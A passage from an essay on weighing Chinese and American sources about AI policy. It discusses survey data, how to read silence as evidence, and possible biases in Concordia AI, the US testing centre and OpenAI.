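In a KPMG survey of 47 countries that Wang cites, 69 per cent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Wang warns against taking this acceptance at face value because critical views are censored, but she doesn't show how many respondents were hiding their objections. The official can report the 69 per cent with Wang's warning attached, but she shouldn't call it either popular consent or suppressed opposition.

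Silence about a forbidden subject can't show that something is wrong either, since the author would have been silent anyway. But if an author covered a subject every month and then stopped, the silence can be evidence of intervention. The official might think such a stop 50 per cent likely if the authorities had intervened and 10 per cent likely if they hadn't. That ratio of 5 would raise a 50 per cent prior probability of intervention to 83 per cent. A lower prior would give a lower result, and she should first find out whether the person who wrote about the subject had left.

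**Holding foreign sources to a lower standard.** The official may study Concordia AI's funding statement closely and then accept an American source without asking who funds or supervises it. CAISI, the US government testing centre whose results on DeepSeek supported Concordia AI's, is now called CAISSI and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics worry that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though others think the change could bring it more attention and money.

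The DeepSeek test came well before these changes, so they are no reason to drop it. But the official should ask the same questions about the centre's next report as she would about one from CAICT, and she shouldn't take the centre's recent silence as a sign that American models are safe.

American companies have interests too. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, while cheaper Chinese models threaten American companies' sales. A warning from OpenAI about China is therefore partly a statement about a competitor, and the official should discount it accordingly. She can give more weight to what OpenAI admits against its own interest. For example, Rosen acknowledges that OpenAI found no evidence that the Chinese posts about data centres had any meaningful reach beyond the operation itself.

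Writers can also give a one-sided account even when no government or client is pressing them. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a post on an online forum, criticises a 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American group. The post objects to ways of discussing the two countries that hide some truths, emphasise others and encourage readers to think in terms of conflict.

The same standard can justify different discounts for Chinese and American sources. When the American centre stopped publishing, Congress asked why, and the Associated Press could quote a named critic. If a Chinese ministry stopped releasing its test results, far fewer people in China could safely ask why in public. The official may therefore need to discount a Beijing author's account of a ministry more than a Washington author's account of an American agency. On the safeguards of a Chinese company's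 model, though, she might reasonably trust Concordia AI more than an American competitor.
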